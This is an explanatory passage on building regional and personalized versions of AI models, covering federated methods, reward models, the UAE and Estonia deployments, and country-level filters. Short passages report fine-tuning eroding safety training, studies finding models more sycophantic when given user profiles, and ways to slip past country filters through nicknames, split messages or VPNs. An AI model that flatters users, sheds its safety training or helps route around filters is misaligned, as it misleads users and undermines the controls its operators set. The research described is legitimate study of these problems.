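Like federated averaging, merging works only if the versions started from the same weights or very similar ones. In 2025 Typhoon's developers merged their Thai model with a DeepSeek reasoning model. Both came from Llama models with 70 billion weights. With a computing budget of $120, the team produced a model that reasoned about as well as DeepSeek's and kept Typhoon's ability in Thai. Merging is less useful for a norm conflict, because combining Country A's version with Country B's leaves one model that has to give both countries the same answer.

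| Method | What the company runs | What happens when the base changes |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | A complete model for each region | Train every version again |
| Adapter | One base and a small add-on for each region | Train every adapter again |
| Regional reward model | A regional policy, or one policy and a scorer for each region | Keep the scorer if it still judges the new model's text well |
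| Merging | A complete model for each merge | Rebuild the ingredients, then merge again |

A tiny adapter can change a model's behaviour as much as full fine-tuning can, so both need about the same amount of testing. A company with 40 regional versions that updates its base model four times a year has to test 160 versions a year, many of them in languages that few of its safety staff can read.

### Bias against noise

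Whether a region gains from its own version depends on how much its people's ratings differ from the world's and how much feedback they supply. Let δ be the gap between the average rating that people in the region would give a response and the world's average. Individual ratings have a variance of 1 around the regional average.

A pooled estimate has almost no noise, because it draws on so many ratings, but it is off by δ. Its mean squared error is δ². A local estimate is right on average, but with n ratings its mean squared error is 1/n. Local training therefore wins when

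δ > 1/√n.

The threshold is 0.1 with 100 local ratings, 0.05 with 400, and 0.01 with 10,000. A gap of 0.05 is small, amounting to 2.5 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that divides people about evenly.

The company can also mix the two estimates, which statisticians call partial pooling. If the local estimate gets weight w and the pooled one gets 1 − w, the error is w²/n + (1 − w)²δ², which is lowest at w = δ²/(δ² + 1/n). With 400 local ratings, the mean squared errors, multiplied by 10,000, are:

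| Gap δ | Pooled | Local | Best mixture | Weight on local data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4 | 25 | 3.4 | 14% |
| 0.05 | 25 | 25 | 12.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 900 | 25 | 24.3 | 97% |

The best mixture of local and pooled data is never worse than either alone, but finding it requires knowing the gap δ. A company can estimate a typical δ by comparing local and pooled averages on many questions and subtracting the part of the differences expected from noise. This works badly for norm conflicts, where the gap is much larger than usual. If the typical gap is 0.05, the company will give local data half the weight on every question. On a question where the region differs from the world by 0.6, the mixture will be off by 0.3, while 400 local ratings alone would usually have come within 0.1.

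Regional fine-tuning is already a form of partial pooling when it starts from a model trained on everyone's feedback. The KL penalty pulls the regional version back towards that model, so raising the penalty's coefficient, λ, acts like giving local data less weight.

These formulas also assume that all 400 ratings concern the same question. In practice they would cover hundreds of questions, and the model would have to generalize from one to another. Far fewer ratings are enough when the conflict is sharp. Ten comparisons of D with F from Country B would almost certainly all favour F, but the 400 ratings may not include any on that question.

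### Grouping countries that agree

Countries with similar preferences can share a version. If five countries with 400 ratings each agree with one another, training one version on all 2,000 ratings reduces the error from 0.0025 to 0.0005.

The Iterative Federated Clustering Algorithm (IFCA), which Avishek Ghosh and colleagues introduced in 2020, finds such groups without moving the data. The server keeps several models and sends all of them to every client. Each client checks which model fits its data best, trains it, and returns the updated model along with its choice. The server averages the updates within each group, and the process repeats. In tests on rotated images of digits, IFCA beat both a single global model and separate local models.

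IFCA requires someone to choose the number of groups, and it depends on good starting models. If one of the four models begins slightly better than the rest, every country may choose it, leaving the other three untrained. Later methods don't force each client into one group. FedEM, from 2021, gives each client its own mixture of the shared models, so Turkey's could be 70% one model and 30% another.

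Clustering works best when clients differ in one clear way, like the simulated groups that wanted either elementary or PhD-level answers. Countries may agree on some questions but not others. If most of the variation in ratings comes from preferences about reply length, the algorithm will probably group countries by those preferences, and two countries that disagree about whether to tell patients the truth could end up sharing a version.

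### Reward models for seven countries

Oh and colleagues tested regional reward models with PRISM ratings from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They started from two general-purpose reward models, a small one from OpenAssistant and the larger Tülu 3 8B, and set aside 15% of each country's participants for testing.

Their method, Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization (SCPO), has two steps. It first discards most comparisons in which the general reward model already agrees with the country's rater. It then weights the remaining comparisons by

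min(1, e^(general score of chosen response − general score of rejected response)),

so a choice that contradicts the general model strongly counts for less than one that contradicts it slightly. The average percentages of test choices that each version predicted correctly were:

| Training | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No country training | 58.6 | 62.6 |
| All of the country's comparisons | 62.1 | 62.9 |
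| Disagreements only, unweighted | 46.9 | 39.1 |
| All comparisons, weighted | 61.1 | 63.0 |
| SCPO, both steps, adjusted settings | 63.4 | 61.8 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 7 points is for Mexico. On average, the best variant beat ordinary country training by 1.3 points with the small reward model and 0.15 with the larger one. Country training of any kind added less than half a point to the larger model, so a better general reward model may already capture most of these raters' preferences. Some countries had only a few dozen participants, so small differences are weak evidence.

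The version trained only on disagreements predicted 63% of the choices that the small general model had gotten wrong, compared with 27% after ordinary country training. But its overall accuracy fell by 15 points, because in learning what made each country unusual it had forgotten much of what the country shared with others.

SCPO's weights prevent this, but they also reduce the influence of regional preferences that conflict with the general reward model. If that model had learned only from Country A, it would score D above F by 2, and each choice of F by someone in Country B would get a weight of e^(−2), or about 0.14. Oh and colleagues defend the weights as a safeguard against entrenching biased or harmful preferences, and they note that a strong disagreement may be a rater's mistake. But it may also be a norm conflict, which is the main reason to build a regional version.

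They also compared the reward models' scores with survey answers in GlobalOpinionQA. SCPO's average similarity to the answers was 89.7, against 83.0 for the general model. The test covered only four countries, chosen because SCPO had done best there on PRISM. The score for one of them, Australia, fell slightly.

### One reward model for nineteen cultures

A company might not need a separate reward model for each country. Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, trained a single reward model that takes the name of a culture as input along with the question. They took 1,629 norms from existing collections and had language models turn them into 4,192 scenarios from 19 cultures without stating the norm. In one scenario, colleagues at a German workplace give a departing employee a present. The norm is to open it in front of them, but general reward models gave a higher score to a polite answer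 that put off opening it.

To make training data, the team had several models answer the scenarios and a GPT model score the answers. It then tested the reward model by having it pick the best of 16 answers to each of 222 new questions. Its picks averaged 3.92 out of 5, compared with 3.60 for random choice and 3.83 for the best general reward model, a model more than 17 times its size. On CultureForest, a benchmark from other work, its picks scored 60.2, compared with 56.9 for random choice, and all the general reward models scored below random choice.

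Training a policy with the reward model also helped. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 3.27 to 3.69, and to 3.86 when a second model also rewarded it for identifying the relevant norm. The same automatic evaluator scored the training answers and the test, so part of the gain may come from learning what that evaluator rates highly. However, its ratings agreed with people's about as well as people's agreed with each other.

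CRISP therefore offers some support for keeping one shared system and telling it which culture applies, instead of building 19 versions. But the norms came from written collections rather than ratings by people in each country, and Yuan and colleagues warn against treating them as rules for every member of a culture. The shared model would also give the wrong advice to a German who prefers to open the present at home.

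### Can regional training undo earlier training?

A regional version inherits the base model's safety training, but fine-tuning can weaken it even when the new data is harmless. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The share of harmful requests the model complied with rose from 0.3% to 16%. Mixing safety examples into the data reduced the damage but didn't remove it.

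That experiment used an old, small model and no regional data, so its figures are weak evidence of how much a current assistant would lose. They do show why a company can't test the base model once and assume that its regional versions are safe. In the experiment by Cohere's researchers, by contrast, training on local harms also reduced global ones. The content of the regional data probably matters more than the fact that it is regional.

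The evidence on other abilities is also mixed. In the CRISP experiments, training with the cultural reward alone raised scores on a separate test of cultural knowledge by 4 to 7 points, but it worsened answers to questions where the original policy had already identified the norm clearly. Training with a general reward model instead cut Qwen3-4B's CultureForest score from 56 to 24. Yuan and colleagues attribute a much smaller drop in another run to badly formatted output, which may also explain part of this one.

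### The United Arab Emirates

OpenAI has offered partner countries a "customized ChatGPT" for their citizens through its OpenAI for Countries programme. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026), published in February by the news site Semafor, reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an AI conglomerate, on a version for the United Arab Emirates. G42's chairman is the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president.

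OpenAI officials told Semafor that the version was for use by the government. People familiar with the project said it would accommodate the local dialect, political outlook and limits on speech. One unnamed person who worked on the chatbot said the UAE hopes it will follow the monarchy's political line. Details were still under discussion, and OpenAI planned to keep offering the global ChatGPT in the country, with changes where Emirati law prohibits certain content.

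OpenAI published its approach to localization on the day of the report. It confirmed a pilot in Estonia and said it was exploring others, but didn't name the UAE. It also ruled out changing the substance or balance of facts, a limit that would be hard to reconcile with following a government's political line.

OpenAI still had not released a UAE version by November 2026, when it signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi. *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), a state news agency report published by Gulf News, describes work on permits, investment and energy, and a five-year deal to spread OpenAI's technology in government, business and schools. It doesn't mention a version of ChatGPT tuned for the country.

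The agreements involve running OpenAI's models in Emirati data centres, but running a model locally doesn't change its weights. Local deployment can also leave a country with older models and fewer features. According to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*, the in-country service supported only GPT-5.2 in August 2026, five months after the Oversight Board audited that model, and it lacked image generation and several other features. Keeping a local service up to date would be even harder if the company also had to retrain each model.

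### Estonia

Students use the Estonian version, which ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation* describes as an adapted OpenAI model that directs them to think further instead of giving them answers. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, the foundation AI Leap runs the programme, and OpenAI and University of Tartu researchers helped build the app, which is based on ChatGPT but behaves very differently.

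In its February statement, OpenAI said the pilot incorporates local curricula and teaching methods. It didn't say whether the Estonian version has its own weights, and a company could do much of this with instructions alone. In May, OpenAI (2026) reported that the deployment had reached more than 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers, and described localizing the tools as part of the next phase. But that month Estonia's education minister said about half of the 20,000 upper secondary students were using the platform and the rest would join in the summer, Fintech Baltic reported. The programme is expanding to vocational schools in the 2026/27 school year, according to Eurydice, the EU's education information network.

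Students have not been enthusiastic so far. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of a report OpenAI published in November, gives the app's average satisfaction score as 3.07 out of 5, from 182 respondents. There are no results on learning yet. Students may underrate a tutor that refuses to write their essays, so their ratings would be a poor signal to train on.

The Innovator reports that Estonia's agreement prohibits OpenAI and Google from training their language models on student data. The Estonian version therefore reflects what educators and officials think students need more than what students reward in their feedback.

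### Regional models on open weights

A country can avoid negotiating with an American company by adapting a model whose weights are public. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, trained the first of its SEA-LION models for Southeast Asia from scratch in 2023. It later switched to open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba and trained them further. These were stronger starting points, but AI Singapore had to repeat the regional work on each new model.

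SEA-LION and Typhoon mainly improve how a model handles the region's languages, and neither directly tests training on conflicting norms. Open weights matter for norms because people who use them don't have to follow OpenAI's limits on localization. A government could train an open model to follow its political line without asking the original developer, and a dissident group could train one to oppose that line.

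### Whose majority?

Regional versions can fail minorities within each country. If 70% of a country's people want F and 30% want D, a version that always answers F fails the 30%, who might have received the answer they wanted from a global model. According to Oh and colleagues, grouping people by country can hide internal minorities. Even a national majority may not get its way if officials decide what the version should say. Nearly nine in ten residents of the UAE are foreigners, so a chatbot that followed the monarchy's line would reflect the views of a government that most of its users have no part in choosing.

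Supporters of regional versions reply that a global model also imposes a majority's norms, and that this majority is foreign. Estonian has only about a million speakers, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. They could never outvote the rest of the world in a shared pool of feedback. In an article by the e-Governance Academy, Visak, who heads AI Leap, calls the technology "the face of its makers". The article adds that how a model talks about politics, culture and values comes from the people who built it.

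The numbers support this reply in the 70/30 country, because a global model that answered D would fail 70% of the people instead of 30%. The reply is much weaker when a government chooses the answers, since the regional version then need not match what most residents want. The objection is also weaker if people can still use the global version, as OpenAI planned for the UAE, but people whose school or ministry provides only the regional version have less choice.

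A country could also build versions for its minorities, but each would have less data. More than a quarter of Estonia's residents speak Russian as their first language. A version for the students among them could learn from the ratings of at most a few thousand people, and under the current agreement OpenAI couldn't train on those ratings either.

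## Personalization layers: one shared model that answers users differently

In the grandmother example, a personalization layer would let one shared assistant answer D (the doctor should tell her) in Country A and F (the family should decide) in Country B. As with separate regional versions, average utility would be 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.76, compared with 0.64 for F, the best single answer. Only Country A's users would gain, because F already gives Country B's users what they want.

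This gain depends on the layer identifying users' countries correctly. If it does so for a fraction q of users in each country, average utility is 0.24 + 0.52q, which exceeds 0.64 only when q is above 77%. Giving D to someone from Country B lowers that user's utility by 1, compared with 0.2 for giving F to someone from Country A. A layer that maximizes expected utility would therefore answer F unless the probability that the user came from Country A was at least 83%.

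### Shared layers and private ones

The idea of splitting a model into shared and private parts comes from federated learning. In FedPer, which Manoj Arivazhagan and colleagues introduced in 2019, every client trains a whole network but sends only the lower layers to the server for averaging. The top layers, which turn the network's internal description of an input into an answer, stay with the client.

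Ditto, from 2021, gives each client a complete model of its own and penalizes it for straying from the shared one. A client chooses its weights v to minimize

own loss(v) + (μ/2)‖v − w‖²,

where w holds the shared weights. In the earlier example of client drift, Client 1's loss was w², Client 2's was 9(w − 1)², and the best shared weight was 0.9. With μ = 2, Client 1 settles at 0.45 and Client 2 at 0.99. Client 1's loss falls from 0.81 to 0.20 and Client 2's from 0.09 to almost zero, whereas no change to the shared weight could have helped both. A smaller μ would let Client 1 move closer to its own optimum, but it would also make Client 1 depend more on its own data, which may be scarce.

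Kim and colleagues found that this arrangement can work even when the shared reward model initially does no better than chance. In their simulation of four groups with conflicting preferences, such as for elementary or PhD-level responses, accuracy rose to 93% after each client trained the shared model for ten more steps on its own comparisons. Clients that started from a model of their own group reached 91%, while those that started from a model trained on pooled data reached only 52%.

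According to the researchers, every client has to detect whether a response is PhD-level, and clients differ only in whether they prefer such responses. Averaging their models strengthens this shared ability and cancels out their opposing preferences. A few training steps can then adapt the averaged model to either preference.

When the groups were unequal in size, the shared model favoured the majority so strongly that the opposing tastes did not cancel out, and accuracy was only 62% after ten steps of local training. It rose to 92% when every round drew clients equally from the four groups, and to 91% when the shared training ran twice as long without balancing. Gains were much smaller for the 34 real annotators of Reddit summaries. Local training raised accuracy from 60.8% to 63.0%, or from 60.6% to 64.4% with balanced sampling. Jiang and Sarkar's private adapters were likewise only competitive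 with ordinary federated DPO at predicting each client's choices.

### Inferring a hidden preference

A system can also infer a user's preferences from past choices and feed the result into a shared reward model. In variational preference learning, which Sriyash Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, each user has a hidden variable z, a short list of numbers that stands for whatever makes their choices differ from other people's. A small network called an encoder reads the user's comparisons and estimates z, along with the uncertainty of the estimate. The reward model then adjusts its scores according to z. Training maximizes

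fit to the user's choices − weight × KL(estimate of z, default distribution).

The KL term holds the estimate near a default that is the same for everyone, unless the user's choices justify moving it.

Koo and colleagues explain why this tends to fail in federated training, where each client may hold few comparisons. The penalty for moving z applies once per client, but the benefit grows with every comparison that z helps to predict. Suppose that moving z far enough to mark a client as belonging to Country A adds a penalty of 2.3 and improves the fit by 0.33 per comparison. With five comparisons, the total benefit is about 1.6, which is less than the penalty, so z stays at the default. With ten, the benefit is 3.3, so z moves. If z stays at the default for everyone, the reward model gives all users the same scores, as global averaging does. This failure, called posterior collapse, is more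 likely when each client holds only one kind of preference, because the client's own data doesn't show how it differs from others.

To prevent the collapse, Koo's team replaces the common default with a blend of other clients' estimates, and each client learns which of the others to give more weight. The server also sorts clients into groups, and training pulls each client's z towards a marker for its group while keeping the markers far apart. The team tested this on an Anthropic dataset, giving half the clients only comparisons about helpfulness and the other half only comparisons about harmlessness. GPT-4o judged the trained model's responses against those of a fixed baseline. These are the win rates for Gemma 2B:

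| Method | Helpful, 10 clients | Harmless, 10 clients | Helpful, 100 clients | Harmless, 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedBiscuit (no personalization) | 52% | 82% | 43% | 76% |
| Hidden variable with a common default | 67% | 89% | 53% | 80% |
| Koo and colleagues' method | 73% | 96% | 60% | 92% |

The version with a common default also beat FedBiscuit, so its hidden variable probably hadn't collapsed completely. In a separate test, the new method worked well for clients that had taken no part in training. It inferred z from their comparisons without changing any weights, and its win rate for helpfulness was 63%, compared with 65% for clients it had trained on. The win rate of the version with a common default fell from 56% to 49%.

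The test was easier than the problem a company with users in many countries would face. The clients belonged to two sharply different groups, and the researchers gave the method exactly two markers. The advantage still held with an 80/20 split between the groups. But two countries may disagree about medical candour and agree about nearly everything else, and an encoder that reads a few ordinary comparisons might never detect the difference.

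### Rewards built from a few shared components

The numbers in z have no obvious meaning. Another design makes each user's reward a weighted sum of a few components that everyone shares:

r(user, response) = w₁ × φ₁(response) + w₂ × φ₂(response) + …

Only the weights differ between users. In the grandmother example, let φ₁ measure candour towards the patient (1 for D, 0 for F) and φ₂ measure deference to the family (0 for D, 1 for F). Weights of 0.6 on φ₁ and 0.4 on φ₂ then give exactly the utilities of Country A's users, and weights of 0 and 1 give those of Country B's.

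*LoRe* (2025) and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) both use this design. It is attractive because a company can learn the components from everyone's data and then needs only a few weights for each new user, perhaps from a handful of comparisons. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for treating those weights as exact. This matters in the grandmother example, where F is usually the right answer for a user whose country is uncertain.

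New evidence casts doubt on how much personal weights add. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part, and fitted both to ratings from PRISM and Community Alignment. On Community Alignment, the shared part predicted choices about 3 points more accurately than the general-purpose reward model they started from. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. For new users, learning personal weights from five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

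The method can find personal preferences if they are strong enough. When the team planted two groups with opposite preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Eldagla and colleagues also found that a formatting bug caused the high accuracy reported in *LoRe*. The released code wrapped only the rejected responses in brackets and quotation marks, so a model could spot the preferred response without learning anything about preferences. Fixing the bug cut accuracy from about 98% to 59%.

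These results agree with PRISM-X, in which training on a participant's own ratings barely improved on pooled training. They are weaker evidence about whether separate weights for each country would help. The Community Alignment analysis covered 200 people and used only comparisons in English, and the language restriction probably excluded most of the data from Brazil, France and Italy. Weights trained for a whole country could also draw on far more comparisons than one person provides.

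### Memory and instructions

The cheapest layer leaves the model's weights unchanged. Either the company stores notes about the user or the user writes standing instructions, and the system places this text in the model's input before each question. Users can read and correct these notes, which they can't do with z.

Gârbacea points out two weaknesses of personalizing a model through its prompt. A long user history doesn't fit in the input, so the system has to summarize it and loses detail. Prompts also change a model's surface behaviour more easily than its underlying reasoning. A note that the user's family lives in Nanjing helps only if the shared model has already learned something accurate about families there. If it learned about them mostly from English-language feedback, it may just respond with a cliché.

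### A guarantee for every group at once

The methods described so far assign each user to one country or give them one set of personal weights, but real users belong to many groups. A woman in Recife may be Brazilian, over 45 and a nurse. With 20 yes-or-no groups, there are more than a million possible combinations, far too many to train a separate policy for each. Brodkey and Tamez, working with Aaron Roth, designed a method for training a single policy that covers them all.

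The method takes one prompt and a fixed list of candidate responses. For each group it keeps a specialist, which is a set of probabilities for those responses. Training handles one user at a time:

1. The system looks up the user's groups and mixes their specialists into a single set of probabilities.
2. It draws one response from this mixture and another at random from the rest, and the user picks the better one.
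3. The specialists for that user's groups shift probability towards the winner. Specialists that already favoured the winner more than the mixture did also gain influence over later mixtures.

The final policy averages the mixtures from all rounds. For a new user, it requires the user's groups as input but no further comparisons.

With enough data, no fixed policy can win noticeably more than half its comparisons against this one in any group. From this, Brodkey and Tamez derive a limit on distortion of about β/2 for large β. Nash learning achieves the same limit for the population as a whole, but here it applies to every group at once, measured against the best single policy for that group. Adding groups requires little extra data, but a group with 1% of the users needs about ten times as many comparisons in total as a group with 10%.

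The distortion limit is much lower for groups whose members agree. If nearly all of them share a favourite response, and the KL limit allows the policy to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1. Grouping the users in the grandmother example by country would therefore give D to Country A and F to Country B. Grouping them by a trait unrelated to the conflict would not help. Brodkey and Tamez prove that no method can improve on the β/2 limit in the worst case if groups carry no information about preferences.

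They tested the method on the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. The analysis used 3,369 people and six overlapping groups: everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with less coffee expertise, people with children, and people who work from home. The researchers turned each training participant's ratings into one simulated comparison and measured the results on people they had held back. In each run they recorded the distortion of whichever group did worst, and then averaged over runs:

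| Method | Mean worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
| Groupwise method | 1.08 |
| Equal chance of each coffee, no training | 1.12 |
| Same method without groups | 1.25 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |

Most of the advantage over Nash learning came from avoiding harm. Both methods that ignored groups raised the population's average utility, but they left their worst-off group worse off than picking coffees at random would have. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. The groupwise method scored 1.07 and Nash learning scored 1.36.

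We can learn little about a global assistant from either test. The method stores a probability for every candidate response, which is easy with four coffees, but a chatbot can write countless replies. The researchers had already explored the coffee data, and they chose some groups because those groups' tastes differed from the average. They also required every policy to stay fairly close to an equal mix of the coffees, which kept all the distortions near 1. In the main test, the higher-rated coffee always won. The theory's guarantees don't cover that setting, although the results were similar with noisier choices. The test also involved no norm conflict, since people who prefer one coffee rarely object to a stranger drinking another.

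### When country stands in for the person

A company usually knows a new user's country before anything else about them, so a personalization layer may rely heavily on it. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) tested how models weigh a country's custom against a person's own preference. They built 318,720 test cases from two collections of norms that cover 75 and 149 countries. Each case describes a situation, a local custom and a conflicting preference, such as starting an Indian meal while the food is hot instead of waiting for the host. GPT-4o wrote the preferences, and the team varied the age, gender and nationality of the people involved. The model had to choose between following the custom and allowing the preference.

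GPT-5.4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B allowed the personal preference in about a third of cases, and Mistral 7B in fewer than 1%. Telling the models to balance custom and preference changed this rate by only about one percentage point for five of the six. Country shifted their choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender. Models allowed personal preferences more often in Western and Latin American settings than in much of Asia and the Middle East. Llama allowed them most often in countries including Australia, Brazil and Canada, and least often in countries including Bangladesh and Saudi Arabia.

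Some of this variation may be reasonable. The test used different customs for each country, and breaking some customs causes more offence than breaking others. Borah and colleagues also surveyed 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the country where a scenario took place was the best predictor of their answers too. But participants agreed with each other least about scenarios set in their own country, so people seem to see other countries' customs as more settled than their own.

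The models captured little of that dispute, as their uncertainty correlated only weakly with people's disagreement (at most 0.24). Asking a model to answer as someone of a participant's country, age and gender brought OLMo and Qwen closer to the human answers but moved DeepSeek further away. Most of the models were small, and the forced choice ruled out compromises, so current assistants may do better in conversation.

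A layer that relied on country alone would repeat the outsiders' mistake. Suppose that 70% of a country's people favour F and the other 30% favour D, and that people who favour D make some related choice 80% of the time, while people who favour F make it 30% of the time. Before seeing any choices, the system should estimate a 30% chance that a user favours D. It should raise that estimate to 53% after the user makes the related choice once, and to 75% after the user makes it again. A system that stereotypes its users would leave the estimate at 30%.

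### The case for learning personal preferences

Gârbacea argues that assistants should learn each person's preferences instead of an average. A rating reflects the user's expertise, values and culture, the task, and how rushed the user is, and averaging discards most of this. People can also be in the minority on several matters at once. If 60% of people share the majority's preference on each of five unrelated matters, only 8% share it on all five, so a model that always follows the majority suits few people completely. In this view, personalization helps people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off.

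That is true of the grandmother example as long as users care only about their own answers. As evidence that personalization works, Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized tasks such as writing headlines in a particular author's style. A model can learn a person's style from their writing more easily than it can learn their views on truth-telling, and the results from PRISM and Community Alignment suggest the gains may not carry over to values.

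The most immediate objection is that a model that knows what users think may just agree with them. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models with stored user profiles were generally more flattering in this way, though Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5.1 were not. *OP-Bench* (2026) distinguishes flattery about facts, flattery about values, and agreement with "memories" that the system never stored. The usual reply is that a model can consider a user's views without echoing them. This works well for facts, since an assistant can advise a family in Country B to decide for themselves and still correct their belief that patients never suspect anything.

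On questions about values, a model may give the same answer whether it is flattering the user or respecting a norm. One way to tell the difference is to keep the user's country and family circumstances fixed and change only the opinion the user expresses. If the advice flips whenever the opinion does, the model is probably flattering the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses a related design, in which the user's profile either matches or doesn't match the question.

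Personalization could also isolate people from other views. A user in Country B who always receives F may never learn that families elsewhere choose differently, which might have changed their mind. Gârbacea replies that shared models narrow opinion as well, citing a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. The risk from personalization remains, however, and Gârbacea proposes requiring some diversity in what each user sees. In this example, the assistant could recommend F and mention that many doctors would tell the patient.

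Privacy is harder to protect, because the layer depends on information about people. A weight for deference to the family records part of someone's values, and a system can infer religion or politics from preferences that look harmless. Gârbacea proposes collecting less data, keeping it on users' devices, adding noise to protect privacy, and letting people inspect and delete their profiles. Each of these helps, but the first three also give the layer less to learn from. A policy based on a few broad groups needs less information about each person but leads to more stereotyping.

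### Harm to people outside the conversation

A personalization layer tailors answers to the person typing. The average utility of 0.76 includes only the grandchildren who ask the question, not their grandmothers. The Chinese meta-analysis described earlier found that patients and their relatives often want different things, so a layer that learned the relatives' wishes perfectly would help many of them overrule the patient.

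Gârbacea proposes limits on what a model may personalize. Tone, format and level of detail can vary by user, but personalization on value-laden topics needs safeguards such as transparency and user control. Factual accuracy, safety information and the handling of anything that could harm other people should stay the same for everyone.

The grandmother's case shows how hard that division is to apply. If advice to conceal a diagnosis can harm her, the rule requires one answer everywhere, and the company must again choose between D and F for both countries. Gârbacea suggests setting such limits through open deliberation that people can contest, but the participants would still need a rule for combining their views. An assistant could avoid part of the problem by adapting its tone and explanation to the grandchild while advising families in every country to ask the grandmother how much she wants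 to know. This is Response G, which has an average utility of only 0.58 in the example, but that figure also leaves out the grandmother.

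## Per-market guardrails: filters and rules applied by country

A company can also leave the model as it is and add a per-market guardrail, which is a filter, instruction or block that applies only in certain countries. A guardrail requires no training, so a company can add or change one quickly.

In the grandmother example, suppose the company keeps the globally averaged assistant, which answers D (the doctor should tell her) 91% of the time, and adds a rule for Country B. If a filter blocks D there, 91% of Country B's users get no answer, which probably helps them no more than D did. The company could have the assistant write new drafts until one gives F (the family should decide), which would take about 11 drafts on average. An instruction to leave the decision to the family would take much less computation. If the model always followed it, average utility would rise from 0.39 to 0.75,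 almost matching the 0.76 from separate regional versions.

A filter can only take answers away, so it suits laws that ban content better than norms that call for different advice.

### The path of a request

Suppose someone in Bangkok asks for a satirical limerick about the Thai king, and the company has decided to enforce Thai law in Thailand. The system first has to work out which country the user is in. It can check the network address, payment card or account settings, but these can point to different countries. A Thai family on holiday in Melbourne has an Australian connection and a Thai card. The connection is the better guide for a law about insulting the king, because most laws depend on where a person is. The card is the better guide for advice about the grandmother, because the family keeps its norms when it travels.

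A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through another country, so someone in Bangkok can appear to be in Melbourne and avoid the Thai rules. An employee in Sydney whose company routes its traffic through Bangkok can also be placed under the Thai rules by mistake. These errors especially affect small countries. If a country with 1 million users borders one with 50 million, and the system places 1% of the neighbour's users on the wrong side of the border, a third of the people under the small country's rules don't live there.

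Next, the system selects the rules. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) acknowledges that legality can depend on both the developer's location and the user's. Someone has to turn each statute into a list of subjects that software can recognize. Companies have a reason to make that list too broad, because they pay the fine if it is too narrow, while an overly broad list mostly hurts users.

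A classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories, then checks the prompt. It can miss a request that uses a nickname for the king or spreads the question over several messages. It can also pass a harmless prompt that leads to a banned answer. For example, a full reply to a question about famous Thai court cases over insults to the king might repeat the insults.

If the prompt passes, the system may add instructions that the user doesn't see. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec calls these instructions system messages. Only OpenAI can write them, and they override instructions from users and from outside developers, who may not know they exist. However, the model may not follow them. When Borah and colleagues told six models to balance local custom against personal preference, five barely changed their choices.

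Another classifier can check the answer. Assistants usually display text as they write it, so the company must either make everyone wait for the check or withdraw sentences that the user has already read. Finally, the system can show the user a notice of what it withheld, but the notice can cover only what the guardrail removed. If the model itself has learned to leave something out, no notice appears, and the user may think the answer is complete.

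### Products that other firms build

Many people use a model through another company's product. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that the model's developer, the firm that runs it and the person asking the questions are often three different parties. Suppose a travel agency in Singapore offers a chatbot to customers in Thailand. The requests reach the model's developer from the agency's server, so they all have a Singapore network address. The Model Spec says that in such applications the assistant can't know whether there is a separate end user. The rules for Thailand would apply only if the agency passed on each customer's location or enforced the rules itself.

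Ansari rated 20 controls that act when a model is in use and found that 15 use technology already in commercial service. However, the ratings hold only if the firm running the model cooperates and the users have limited technical skill. Ansari also found that further training can remove controls built into the model, while controls on the platform around it can survive. This favours filters outside the model, as long as people use the model on a platform that has them.

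### When the banned subject is rare

Even an accurate filter makes mostly wrong blocks if few requests concern the banned subject. Suppose that 1,000 of a million requests concern it, and that the filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It makes

0.95 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 999,000 = 950 + 9,990 = 10,940 blocks,

of which about 91% are mistakes. It also lets 50 of the banned requests through.

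The company might not notice this in testing. If half the prompts in a test set concern the banned subject, only about 1% of the same filter's blocks would be mistakes. The company would have to cut the rate of wrong flags from 1% to just under 0.1% to make wrong blocks no more common than correct ones in real use.

A second check can help or hurt, depending on how the company combines the two. The figures below assume two filters that are equally accurate and make independent errors:

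| Rule | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Banned requests missed | Share of blocks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 950 | 9,990 | 50 | 91% |
| Block if either filter objects | 998 | 19,880 | 2 | 95% |
| Block only if both object | 903 | 100 | 97 | 10% |

Blocking a request only when both filters flag it removes 99% of the wrong blocks but misses 47 more banned requests. Most users would probably accept that tradeoff, but a government that fines the company for every miss might not. Real filters also tend to make the same mistakes. For example, a tourist who asks what Thai law forbids people to say about the king uses nearly the same words as someone who wants to say those things, so both filters may flag the question.

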